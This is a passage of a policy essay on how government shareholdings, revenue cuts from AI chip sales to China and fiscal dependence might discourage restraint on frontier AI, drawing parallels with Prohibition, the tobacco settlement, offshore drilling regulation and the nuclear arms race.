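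President Trump likes the idea of the government owning shares in AI companies. In June he told reporters that the American public could become "a partner" in AI, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible holdings. Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026).

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. News of OpenAI's offer of a stake came days after Washington had delayed GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a political move to win favour. OpenAI first suggested the idea long before the delay, so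 the delay can't have been the original reason, though it may have made the idea more attractive.

In July a person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary. According to Axios, a deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the CHIPS Act, which the government used for its Intel deal, doesn't cover AI labs. Accounts of the government's portfolio in the autumn mentioned no stake in a frontier developer.

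Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act goes much further. It would impose a 50 per cent tax, payable in stock, on companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, describes a seven-member commission, chosen by the president from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress and confirmed by the Senate. The commission would vote the shares in the public interest. Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The plan also includes board representation, according to Fortune (2026).

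Sanders's plan for paying out the money works against that purpose. Each year the fund could distribute 5 per cent of its value, about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. It could not sell shares, so it would have to pay this from company dividends. The fund would own half of each company, and private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. That is more than twice the US profits that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together reported for 2025. A commission that had promised everyone $1,000 would need AI profits to grow very quickly.

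Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and Roll Call gave it little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers and could reintroduce it, but Trump could veto it.

Congress could pass the tax through budget reconciliation. But Senate rules exclude from reconciliation bills any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other aim, and a commission that votes on company policy might well fail that test. Congress could then end up passing the part of Sanders's plan that gives the government money without the part that gives it control.

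### Gulf funds as shareholders

Gulf governments already own shares in AI developers. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026, shortly before SpaceX acquired xAI. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Has Discussed Raising Money From Saudi Arabia, Indian Investors* that the Saudi fund itself has also talked to OpenAI about investing.

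All of these are minority holdings, but an investor can have influence without votes. In 2024, when the bankrupt exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares, Anthropic objected to Saudi buyers on security grounds. By July 2025, Anthropic was ready to take Gulf money. In a memo to staff that *Wired* obtained, Dario Amodei warned that investors who might join later funding rounds gain some soft power because the company hopes to please them. A company that has to raise money every year is more susceptible to this influence than one that can fund itself.

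The Gulf states cannot regulate a laboratory in California, so owning shares in one doesn't weaken any regulator of their own. If the US government restricted training, the Gulf states would lose money and could only complain or withhold future investment. Owning shares would be more awkward for the United States, because the same government would hold the shares and decide whether to restrict training.

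### What a training pause would cost a public shareholder

Suppose the US government had accepted a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion. If a pause in training then cut the company's value by 40 per cent, the government would lose $17 billion on paper, about as much as it collects in revenue every 28 hours. The table compares this with larger holdings, using Anthropic's value at its listing and Sanders's estimate for his fund.

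| Public stake | Value | Paper loss if shares fall 40% | Loss as a share of annual federal revenue | Loss per US resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $17 billion | 0.3% | $50 |
| 5% of OpenAI and of Anthropic | $118 billion | $47 billion | 0.9% | $140 |
| 50% of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | $2.8 trillion | 52% | $8,200 |

The government has already had a loss of the size shown in the first row. Its Intel stake rose as high as $61 billion and had fallen to about $41 billion by late October 2026, according to 金融界. Roytburg explains that federal accounts treat a share purchase as spending and have very little means of recording what comes back, so the rise didn't appear in any budget document. The fall wouldn't appear in one either, but officials might still care about the share price because they had presented the investment as a success.

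The racing model gives a similar result. The treasury with a fifth of AI profit and ten times as much other income preferred pacing when the hazard exceeded 0.2 per cent a year. A 5 per cent stake would give it another 4 per cent of the profit, since shareholders are paid after tax, and raise that threshold only to about 0.23 per cent. Owning half the shares would raise its total claim to 60 per cent of AI profit and the threshold to 0.5 per cent. A 50 per cent stake would therefore give the government a strong fiscal reason to go easy on a company, but a 5 per cent stake only a weak one.

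The last column of the table may matter more than the government's own finances. Axios reports that the shares from OpenAI's plan could go into the "Trump accounts" that the government has set up for children, where families would see the balance. A loss of $50 is easy to forgive, but a loss of $8,200 each would probably lead voters to end a restriction within one election.

Senator Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the loss, not the federal government. The government would lose no cash, since it would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fall in value could still hurt it politically because people would by then be relying on the payments.

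Alaska shows how strongly people can feel about payments from the state. In 2016 its governor, Bill Walker, cut the annual dividend from the oil fund roughly in half, to $1,022, because falling oil prices had caused a budget deficit. He abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and the winner had promised to restore the full payment. Walker had other problems too, but the dividend has remained hard to cut since he left office.

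### Votes, board seats and information

Shares can also give a government ways to slow a company down. Sanders is relying on votes, which are less useful than he suggests because shareholders elect directors and approve mergers but don't vote on training runs. At Anthropic, the founders' special shares would also limit what an outside owner of half the stock could do, unless the law abolished those shares.

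A government director would at least learn about models that a company had not yet released. This would help with the problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model that firms can race in secret. But a government can get that information without buying shares, by requiring companies to disclose it or to admit evaluators.

A better argument for public ownership is that the government could own part of every developer. In the racing model, a firm with a rival that always races will slow down by itself only at a hazard above 6 per cent a year, because it loses business to that rival. Someone who owned equal shares in both firms would not mind which of them got the business. This owner would want both to slow down at any hazard above 3 per cent and, with enough votes, could make them. (Fudenberg and Koh do not consider shared ownership, so this is an extension of their model.)

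Owning half of every company might be enough for that, but owning 5 per cent would not. A stake in just one developer would be worse than none, because the government would profit when that company beat the others. Shared ownership also leaves the gap below 3 per cent, where an owner who cared only about dividends would race. Only an instruction to protect the public, like the one Sanders wants to give his commission, would close that gap.

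### How governments treat plants that governments own

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) provides some evidence on what happens when regulators oversee public property. It compares publicly and privately owned facilities under two American environmental laws that apply the same rules to both. The study covers more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

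| | Publicly owned facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: breaking the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals: high-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| Water utilities: health violations | 14% more |
| Water utilities: monitoring violations | 29% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals in violation: any punitive sanction | 1% less likely |
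| Power plants and hospitals in violation: a fine | 20% less likely |
| Water utilities in violation: formal enforcement | 3% less likely |

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the violations to the position public managers are in. A private utility can often recover the cost of new equipment from its customers, while a city that raises water rates has to answer to voters. A city can also appeal to politicians when a regulator puts pressure on it. And a fine doesn't hurt a public body's owners the way it hurts shareholders, because taxpayers end up paying it.

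Cities and counties own most of these public facilities outright, and state or federal agencies regulate them. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be different, because profit-seeking managers would still run the company and private investors would still bear most of any fine. The study is therefore a better warning about Schneier and Sanders's proposal to turn the labs into public agencies. Those agencies would have no share price to protect, but city waterworks have none either and still broke the law more often than private companies did.

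The enforcement figures are less alarming than the violation figures. Regulators were much less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals than private ones, but almost as likely to punish them in some way.

A government with a minority stake in an AI company could gain money by fining it but lose money by pausing its training. If the government owned 5 per cent of OpenAI and fined it $1 billion, the government's shares might lose $50 million in value, but it would collect the $1 billion. If it paused training instead, it would collect nothing to offset the fall in its shares. A government that wanted to look strict without losing much money would choose the fine.

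### A cut of chip sales to China

Revenue shares create a more direct conflict, because the government gets paid only if it allows the sales. The main example is the sale of US AI chips to China. In April 2025 the US government began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. He had first asked for 20 per cent.

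Lawyers raised two objections. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour charge on exported goods under that ban. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars the government from charging a fee in connection with an application for an export licence. The government could reply that the companies agreed to pay, but a company that needs a licence is not bargaining freely, and it is unlikely to sue because it wants to keep the licence. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, opposes any trade of export permissions for revenue, arguing that markets need general rules rather than personal bargains.

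The government then got around the constitutional problem by collecting its cut as a tax on imports. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, which has about six times the H20's computing performance, to approved Chinese customers for a 25 per cent cut. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for these sales case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. It required the chips to be tested in the United States before they went on to China, and Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on them when they arrived from Taiwan.

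The sums have been tiny. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the three months to October 2025, and AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of that year. A 15 per cent cut of both would be $66 million, which is less than seven minutes of federal revenue. The actual amount may be lower, since Nvidia told investors in August that no regulation yet required the payment. By late February 2026, Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China. The US government had approved only small quantities, and the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying.

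The government's cut would be more noticeable if sales ever rose sharply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, and a quarter of that would be $12.5 billion, which is still only 0.2 per cent of federal revenue.

The government took a 15 per cent cut on sales of a weak chip, the H20, and a few months later a 25 per cent cut on a much stronger one. Money on this scale was probably a minor motive, even though the sequence looks like a government selling its security policy. It had decided to license the H20 before it agreed on the payment. Officials also gave other reasons, such as keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and they were negotiating with China over rare earths at the time. The money may have mattered more as a political excuse, because a president who lets a rival buy advanced chips can at least tell voters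 that they are getting a share of the sales.

The US government has since tightened a different part of the controls. Chinese companies had been using advanced Nvidia chips by renting time on machines in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

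The rule shows that a government with a revenue share can still tighten controls, but it is a fairly easy test because the government was not taking a cut of those overseas rentals and so gave up no such income by restricting them. It could even collect more if Chinese companies now buy more chips directly. A harder test would be withdrawing permission for H200 sales after they had begun to bring in billions.

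Nobody has proposed a similar charge on training, such as a fee for permission to exceed a limit on computing operations. It would have the same flaw as the chip deal, since the government would earn more by granting more exceptions. A cut of all AI sales would discourage restraint less, because companies could keep selling existing models during a pause in training and the government would lose little income at first.

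### Ways to separate the money from the decision

People who worry about political meddling in companies often suggest that the government hold non-voting shares. This would stop a president from using shareholder votes to reward friends or direct a company's products. However, non-voting shares are poorly suited to restraining AI development, because the government would still lose money from a pause but could not vote for one.

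A golden share, by contrast, could give the government a veto over large training runs but no claim on profits, so using the veto would cost it nothing as a shareholder. China has long used something similar. In 2021, a state-backed company took 1 per cent of a main ByteDance subsidiary in China and one of its three board seats.

But the effect of a veto depends on the aims of the official who holds it. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois and dropped the plan when the Trump administration made clear that it would use its golden share. The administration was protecting jobs, and another administration could use a veto over an AI company to protect data centres.

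A diversified fund would reduce the financial conflict without giving the government any control. OpenAI cites the Alaska fund, which is a better model than OpenAI's own proposal. Alaska sells its oil and invests the proceeds in a wide range of other assets, so a limit on drilling would not destroy its existing savings. A fund full of AI developers' shares would be more like keeping the oil. Suppose the government took 5 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic, sold the shares for $118 billion and bought the S&P 500, where AI-linked companies make up about 44 per cent of the value. If a pause cut the developers' value by 40 per cent and that of AI-linked companies in general by 10 per cent, the fund would lose about $5 billion, compared with $47 billion if it had kept the shares.

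Sanders's bill sensibly forbids such sales, because his commission would lose its votes along with the shares. A government therefore has to choose between diversifying and keeping the control that ordinary shares give it.

Norway keeps its oil fund further from ministers than either American proposal would. The central bank manages the fund under rules that parliament approves. The fund invests only abroad, so the government hardly ever regulates a company whose shares the fund owns. The government plans to spend an average of about 3 per cent of the fund's value each year, so a 40 per cent fall in a few companies' share prices would scarcely affect the next year's budget.

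The regulator itself should have no claim on the income. The United States separated safety regulation from revenue collection in offshore drilling after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but it has combined the two functions again for chips. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and made 24 of the 39 deals that Hillman counted. It also issues export licences, and in the summer of 2026 it imposed and then lifted export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. If the department also acquired shares in AI developers, its secretary would be responsible both for their value and for decisions that could reduce it. Moving the shares to another department would cost little, although the president would still be in charge of both departments.

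Faivre and Cen want to use an AI tax to pay for oversight, since governments struggle to afford people who understand the technology. Oversight does need funding, but a regulator whose budget rose and fell with AI sales would benefit from higher sales, somewhat like a shareholder. Congress could avoid this by charging each developer a fixed annual fee that stayed the same during a pause, or by sending the tax to the Treasury and setting the regulator's budget separately.

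## Alcohol, tobacco and offshore oil: earlier tests of revenue against restriction

Governments depended on income from dangerous products long before any considered owning shares in an AI developer. Governments in the United States have collected large sums from alcohol, cigarettes and offshore oil, but they have also banned liquor, discouraged smoking and halted deepwater drilling. It is hard to establish how much the money influenced them, because they often had other motives for the same decisions.

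### Prohibition and the income tax

According to the National Academies, the first internal revenue law Congress passed under the US Constitution was a tax on liquor. In the decades before the First World War, liquor taxes supplied about a third of federal revenue, a share that would be worth $1.8 trillion today. Campaigners had wanted a national ban on alcohol since the mid-nineteenth century. Boudreaux and Pritchard, in *The Price of Prohibition* (1994), argue that Congress could not afford one until the income tax gave it another source of revenue.

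| Year | Income tax | Customs and liquor taxes | Progress of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | $71 million | $519 million | A majority of the House votes for it, short of the two-thirds needed |
| 1916 | $125 million | $461 million | Its supporters gain seats in Congress |
| 1917 | $360 million | $510 million | Congress proposes the Eighteenth Amendment |
| 1918 | $2,314 million | $624 million | States begin to ratify the amendment |
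| 1920 | $3,945 million | $463 million | The ban takes effect |

In October 1917 Congress passed a war tax that it expected to raise $2.5 billion a year. Two months later, when liquor tax revenue had become much easier to give up, Congress sent the Prohibition amendment to the states.

The earlier votes fit this explanation less well. In December 1914 the House voted for a ban by 197 to 190, when the income tax raised less than a fifth as much as customs and liquor taxes. Some of the 197 may have voted yes because they knew the amendment would fail, but probably not all of them did. The Senate approved the amendment in August 1917, before the war tax became law, although Congress was already working on the tax. The war also helped the campaigners directly, because brewers used grain that the army and its allies needed, and many brewers were of German descent. The income tax probably did more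 to remove an obstacle to Prohibition than to create support for it.

Boudreaux and Pritchard have a stronger case on the repeal of Prohibition. During the Depression, income tax receipts fell by 60 per cent between 1930 and 1933, after adjusting for prices, and total federal receipts by 37 per cent. The Democrats' 1932 platform called for repeal in order "to provide therefrom a proper and needed revenue." Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and the states ratified it that December. Liquor's share of federal revenue rose from 2 per cent in 1933 to 13 per cent in 1936. A leader of the campaign in the House said in 1934 that without the revenue argument, repeal would have taken at least ten more years.

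Congress legalised weak beer in March 1933, within three weeks of Franklin Roosevelt's inauguration and before the states had ratified the repeal of Prohibition. The law, whose title began "To provide revenue", taxed the beer at $5 a barrel.

The usual explanation of repeal is that Prohibition had failed. People kept drinking, criminals grew rich by supplying them, and the public turned against the law. Boudreaux and Pritchard reply that governments often leave unpopular laws in place and stop enforcing them, as several US states did with laws against adultery. The comparison isn't very convincing, because an unenforced adultery law does not enrich criminals. Opposition to Prohibition also began well before income tax revenue fell. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923. The federal government could not repeal the amendment alone. Voters in the states chose delegates to decide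 the question, and nearly three-quarters of those voters supported repeal.

Public opinion explains why repeal could win by such a wide margin, but not as well as lost revenue why it came in 1933, after so little organised pressure in the 1920s. Boudreaux and Pritchard wrote in 1994 that taxes were not the only force behind repeal. Boudreaux was less cautious in a 2006 Cafe Hayek blog post, *Taxes, Prohibition, and Politics*, where he claimed that repeal had "next to nothing to do with prohibition's ineffectiveness".

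Repeal may have done little harm to public health in the short run. The Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Prohibition in the United States* reports that Americans drank about as much in the first years after repeal as in the last years before it. By 1933 the government was giving up tax on a great deal of alcohol people were drinking anyway.

### The tobacco settlement and the Illinois bond

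In 1998, 46 US states settled their lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, the largest cigarette companies pay the states every year for as long as they sell cigarettes. The payments rise with inflation and shrink when national cigarette sales fall, so the states effectively receive a share of cigarette revenue.

In March 2003 Nicholas Byron, a judge in Madison County, Illinois, ruled that Philip Morris had misled smokers about "light" cigarettes and ordered it to pay $10.1 billion. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond to guarantee payment if it lost. It wrote to the states' attorneys general to say that it might be unable to make its next settlement payment, according to KFF Health News' *$12B Bond Could Affect Philip Morris Settlement Payments*. That payment, about $2.6 billion, was due on 15 April.

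The attorneys general of 37 states then helped Philip Morris by asking Byron for a smaller bond in the smokers' case. Their states had sued the cigarette companies, of which Philip Morris was the largest, five years earlier. In a press release, the Washington State Office of the Attorney General quoted their request for an amount that "would avoid any adverse effect on payments to the states" and still protect Illinois consumers. On 14 April Byron reduced the bond to $6.8 billion, and Philip Morris announced that it would pay the states on time (Los Angeles Times' *Judge Slashes Philip Morris’ Appeal Bond*).

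California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision* reports that the states seeking a lower bond for Philip Morris also threatened to sue the company if it missed its settlement payment. They told the judge that the money paid for campaigns against smoking, but Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Real Issue in Illinois Case is…* points out that only four states were spending the recommended minimum on prevention in 2003. Most of the settlement money went to other uses, and state budgets were in serious trouble that year.

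Financial exposure did not decide every state's position. California stood to lose the most, $330.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*, yet California Healthline lists it among the states that did not back the company. Illinois did not back Philip Morris either, but it had a financial reason not to, since $3 billion of the award was to go to the state (Madison Historical's *Price v. Philip Morris*). That April, the Illinois Senate rejected a limit on appeal bonds that Philip Morris wanted.

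By April 2003, governments in 17 states had sold investors some $19 billion of bonds backed by future settlement payments, according to *Philip Morris makes tobacco payment, market still leery*. Selling those payments can pass the risk of falling cigarette sales to the investors, so a state might care less about sales afterwards. But the Illinois case frightened buyers, and several governments had to reconsider plans to issue such bonds.

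Most legislatures eventually limited appeal bonds, which the Illinois Senate had refused to do. Florida had already limited them to $100 million in 2000, shortly before a Miami jury awarded smokers $145 billion. Today 47 states either limit these bonds or require none. Apart from state revenue, a good argument for such limits is that a company should be able to appeal without going bankrupt first. The Illinois Supreme Court overturned the award against Philip Morris in 2005 and, after further litigation, ended the case in 2015. California's limit of $150 million is harder to defend with that argument, because it applies only to companies that signed the settlement and their affiliates.

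Smoking nevertheless kept falling, from about 24 per cent of American adults in 1998 to about 11 per cent by the early 2020s. Over the same period, the average state cigarette tax rose from around 40 cents a pack to around $1.90. States therefore discouraged a product that brought them revenue, but a higher tax per pack can increase their income even when fewer packs are sold.

Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs $5, including $1 of state tax, and tobacco companies also pay the states 40 cents for each pack they sell. Every state then raises its tax by 50 cents. Smokers are slow to quit, so a 10 per cent price rise reduces sales by only about 4 per cent.

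| | Packs sold | Tax | Settlement payments | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $1.00 | 100 | $100 | $40 | $140 |
| Tax of $1.50 | 96 | $144 | $38 | $182 |
| Sales stop | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A state that raises its tax alone loses even less of its settlement money, because its payment depends on national sales rather than sales within the state. State finance officials could therefore welcome a slow decline in smoking and still fear the sudden failure of Philip Morris. Health campaigners deserve much of the credit for the taxes and for bans on smoking in bars and offices, but the taxes they asked legislators for would also raise money.

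### The Minerals Management Service

The US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982 because the agency that had been collecting its oil royalties was losing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The new agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected what they owed and inspected their rigs. In the years before 2010 it brought in about $13 billion a year, or roughly half a per cent of federal revenue.

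On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. The well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil before engineers capped it in July. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It also found that demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for faster permits had often led the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, to put development ahead of safety.

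In one of the commission's examples, the agency had tried under several administrations to make companies adopt a documented system for managing safety, but the industry objected and the rule came only after the spill. The agency also wanted fuller accident reports, which would have helped it spot dangerous trends. It dropped that plan when the White House budget office agreed with the companies that compliance would cost too much. Bob Graham, who co-chaired the commission, said the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

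Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, doubts that a conflict inside the agency was the main problem. The staff who collected money worked in Colorado, those who regulated drilling worked mostly near the Gulf, and the two groups had trouble even exchanging production data. The agency was notorious for employees who accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with industry contacts, but Carrigan found that most of this happened in the revenue unit, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). Carrigan puts more weight on the fact that Congress, presidents and the public all wanted more oil.

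Congress lost interest in the agency's safety work. Agency staff testified at 22 congressional hearings on regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at only one between 1996 and 2009. In that later period, they testified at 20 hearings on revenue.

Those numbers are some evidence that legislators cared about the money. But in 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases to encourage drilling, which would make little sense if its aim were royalties. Companies bid more for leases afterwards, so the government recovered some of what it gave up. On balance, the waiver supports Carrigan's view that politicians wanted production for its own sake as well as for the income. The commission's account fits this view, since it also describes political pressure from outside the agency, which reorganising the agency could not remove.

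| Date | What the government or the public did |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The Interior Department suspends new deepwater drilling for six months and announces the agency's break-up |
| October 2010 | The department lifts the suspension early, under pressure from the industry and Gulf states; revenue collection moves to a separate office |
| February 2011 | The department approves the first new deepwater permit |
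| March 2011 | Gallup finds that people prefer economic growth to environmental protection by 18 points, up from 15 just before the spill |
| October 2011 | Leasing and safety move into separate bureaus |
| January 2012 | President Obama promises to open more than 75 per cent of potential offshore oil and gas resources |
| July 2026 | The department merges leasing and safety again |

The suspension hurt local budgets as well as companies. In a staff report from the Republican-led House Oversight Committee (2012), local officials complained of severe shortages from lost taxes.

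According to Carrigan, the break-up changed little in practice. The leasing and safety bureaus kept the same New Orleans office and computer system, and officials identified 49 links between them that had to keep working. The commission had wanted a stronger reform, and *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (2011) asked Congress for an independent safety authority, funded by industry fees and led by a head whose fixed term would span presidencies. Congress did not create one, so the Interior Secretary was able to reverse part of the reform with a four-page order.

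That order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps revenue collection separate. It argues that the companies' operational failures caused the disaster and that two bureaus duplicated each other's work. People who investigated the old system warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight (Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Weeks later the department proposed looser safety requirements for Arctic drilling (Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). The merged agency's acting director then left for Halliburton (Patteson (2026), in *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*).

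The technical rules have outlasted the suspension and the separate bureaus. According to the 2026 order, tougher standards for well control and blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, remain in force. Companies can follow these rules and keep drilling, so the rules cost the government and the Gulf states much less than a suspension does.

### What carries over to frontier AI

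Even small sums sometimes influenced officials. The payment that 37 attorneys general wanted to protect was about half a per cent of what US states spent from their general funds that year, but it was due within weeks and states had already budgeted for it. The US Treasury's income from AI is modest, but it could still give officials a reason to protect AI companies if any of it becomes a fixed annual payment, such as a dividend that pays for a popular programme. Taxes that arrive in irregular amounts from many people are less likely to lead officials to defend one company.

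Cigarettes are the closest financial parallel to restricting the training of new models while leaving existing ones on sale. A government that could keep taxing existing models would have much more to fear from a court award that bankrupted a developer than from such a restriction. It might therefore accept a limit on training but still protect AI companies from lawsuits, perhaps with the same kind of bond cap. That would be bad for safety if the limit were weak, because the threat of damages is one of the few things that make a company consider harm to other people.

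The Depression had nothing to do with alcohol, but it made Prohibition suddenly expensive after thirteen years. A restriction on AI training could come under the same pressure in a recession that AI did not cause, when politicians were looking for any source of growth. Lifting it would raise revenue more slowly than ending Prohibition did. The beer tax brought in money within weeks, while a company would need months to train a new model, and the wider economy might need years to turn that model into taxable income.

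Limits on frontier AI development should be easier to enforce than Prohibition was, at least while frontier training needs enormous sites. In the 1920s, anyone with sugar, yeast and a still could make liquor illegally.

The harm from AI is much harder to show to voters. Smoking killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, so researchers could count the deaths and legislators could tighten the rules gradually as the evidence grew. The damage from drinking was also easy to see. The Gulf spill was sudden, but people could watch the oil on television, and even then the usual preference for growth returned within eleven months. The disaster that most worries AI researchers has never happened, and it might leave no time for a second attempt at regulation. A smaller AI accident could produce public support for a restriction, but the Gulf case suggests that a government would have months rather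 than years to act on that support.

None of these products offered a military advantage comparable to the one governments expect from AI. Armed forces need oil, but pausing new Gulf wells for a few months did not give a rival country a better weapon. In 1917 military needs helped the campaign against alcohol, because the war effort could use the brewers' grain. Defence officials would probably oppose a president who wanted to halt frontier AI training.

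## Rivalry between states, and why some have more to lose

A defence ministry owns no shares in AI companies and collects no tax from them, yet it may want stronger AI more than any investor does. Military strength is relative, so two countries that both double their arsenals are no safer, though both would be better off if they doubled their incomes. Governments that fear each other can therefore both spend heavily on weapons that earn nothing.

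### The bomb as a public programme

The United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 dollars, according to a 1998 study by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Treasury paid companies to build the weapons and earned no money from them itself.

Fear of a German bomb started the American atomic bomb programme. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason. Fear of the Soviet Union soon replaced fear of Germany. In January 1950 President Truman overruled the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers and ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. By most accounts he asked whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and ended the meeting within minutes. The Soviet Union was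 already working on it, so American restraint alone might not have kept the weapon from being built.

In Britain, prestige also mattered. In October 1946, with the country close to bankruptcy, its two main economic ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, told a cabinet committee that Britain could not afford a uranium enrichment plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, was tired of American condescension and wanted a British bomb with a Union Jack on it, whatever it cost, and he won the argument. Three months later, the prime minister left Dalton and Cripps out of the smaller group of ministers that approved the bomb itself. Finance ministers who urge caution have little influence once their colleagues see a technology as a matter of national standing.

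The two superpowers did eventually limit their arsenals, signing their first agreement on long-range missiles in 1972, when satellites allowed each side to count the other's launchers. By then they had been racing for over two decades, and the total number of warheads kept rising until 1986. They also had an advantage that AI negotiators would lack. Contractors earned money from building warheads, but the rest of the economy had no use for them, so limiting them did little to slow economic growth.

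In the racing model, military rivalry means that a rival's progress hurts a country almost as much as its own progress helps. If β rises from 0.06 to 0.11 in the earlier example, both sides would prefer pacing together even at a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year, but neither would slow down alone against a determined racer until the hazard passed 6 per cent. Military rivals therefore have a lot to gain from an agreement but very little reason to slow down first.

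### How rivalry became an argument against rules

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the political version of this fear the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race and can deal with any damage after winning.

American politicians have often used this argument. When Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025, he called its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. That May, Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing and said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." The same month, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, though it did not become law. Supporters said the ban was needed to stay ahead of China.

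AI companies used the argument too. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and warned that state laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override those state laws. Anthropic asked the government to find and remove barriers to rapid deployment. Dario Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries, but three years later he was asking for a law to slow that development down.

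Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, though the evidence is more circumstantial because the government does not deliberate in public. In a speech to the Politburo in April 2025, Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and warned of its unprecedented risks. China's 2023 rules on generative AI kept strict content controls but dropped a plan to license every service in advance.

The argument assumes that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers down, and that the lead makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If a rival can catch up within months, a country gains little by racing. This also weakens the case for stopping alone, because the country would soon lose its lead.

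In reply to the second belief, Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help innovation. Much of the supporting research concerns environmental law, where a carmaker could respond to an emissions limit by designing a cleaner engine. The comparison works quite well for duties to test a model or secure it against theft, but badly for a restriction on training, since a company can't respond to a ban on more capable models by inventing a better way to make them.

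The third belief matters most, because a lead in a technology that nobody can control would not make a country safer.

### If nobody can control the winner

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in a 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*, that the competition to build superintelligence is more a suicide race than an arms race. In his view, the first country to build it would lose power to the system, along with everyone else. Neither the Chinese Communist Party nor the US Congress wants to lose control of its country, so each government would have a selfish reason to stop its own companies.

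Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion without taking a position on how likely a loss of control is. They start from what supporters of racing believe. In 2024 an official commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to get human-level AI first. Supporters usually argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that, for this to happen, capability would have to leap too suddenly for a rival to keep up, and the AI would have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

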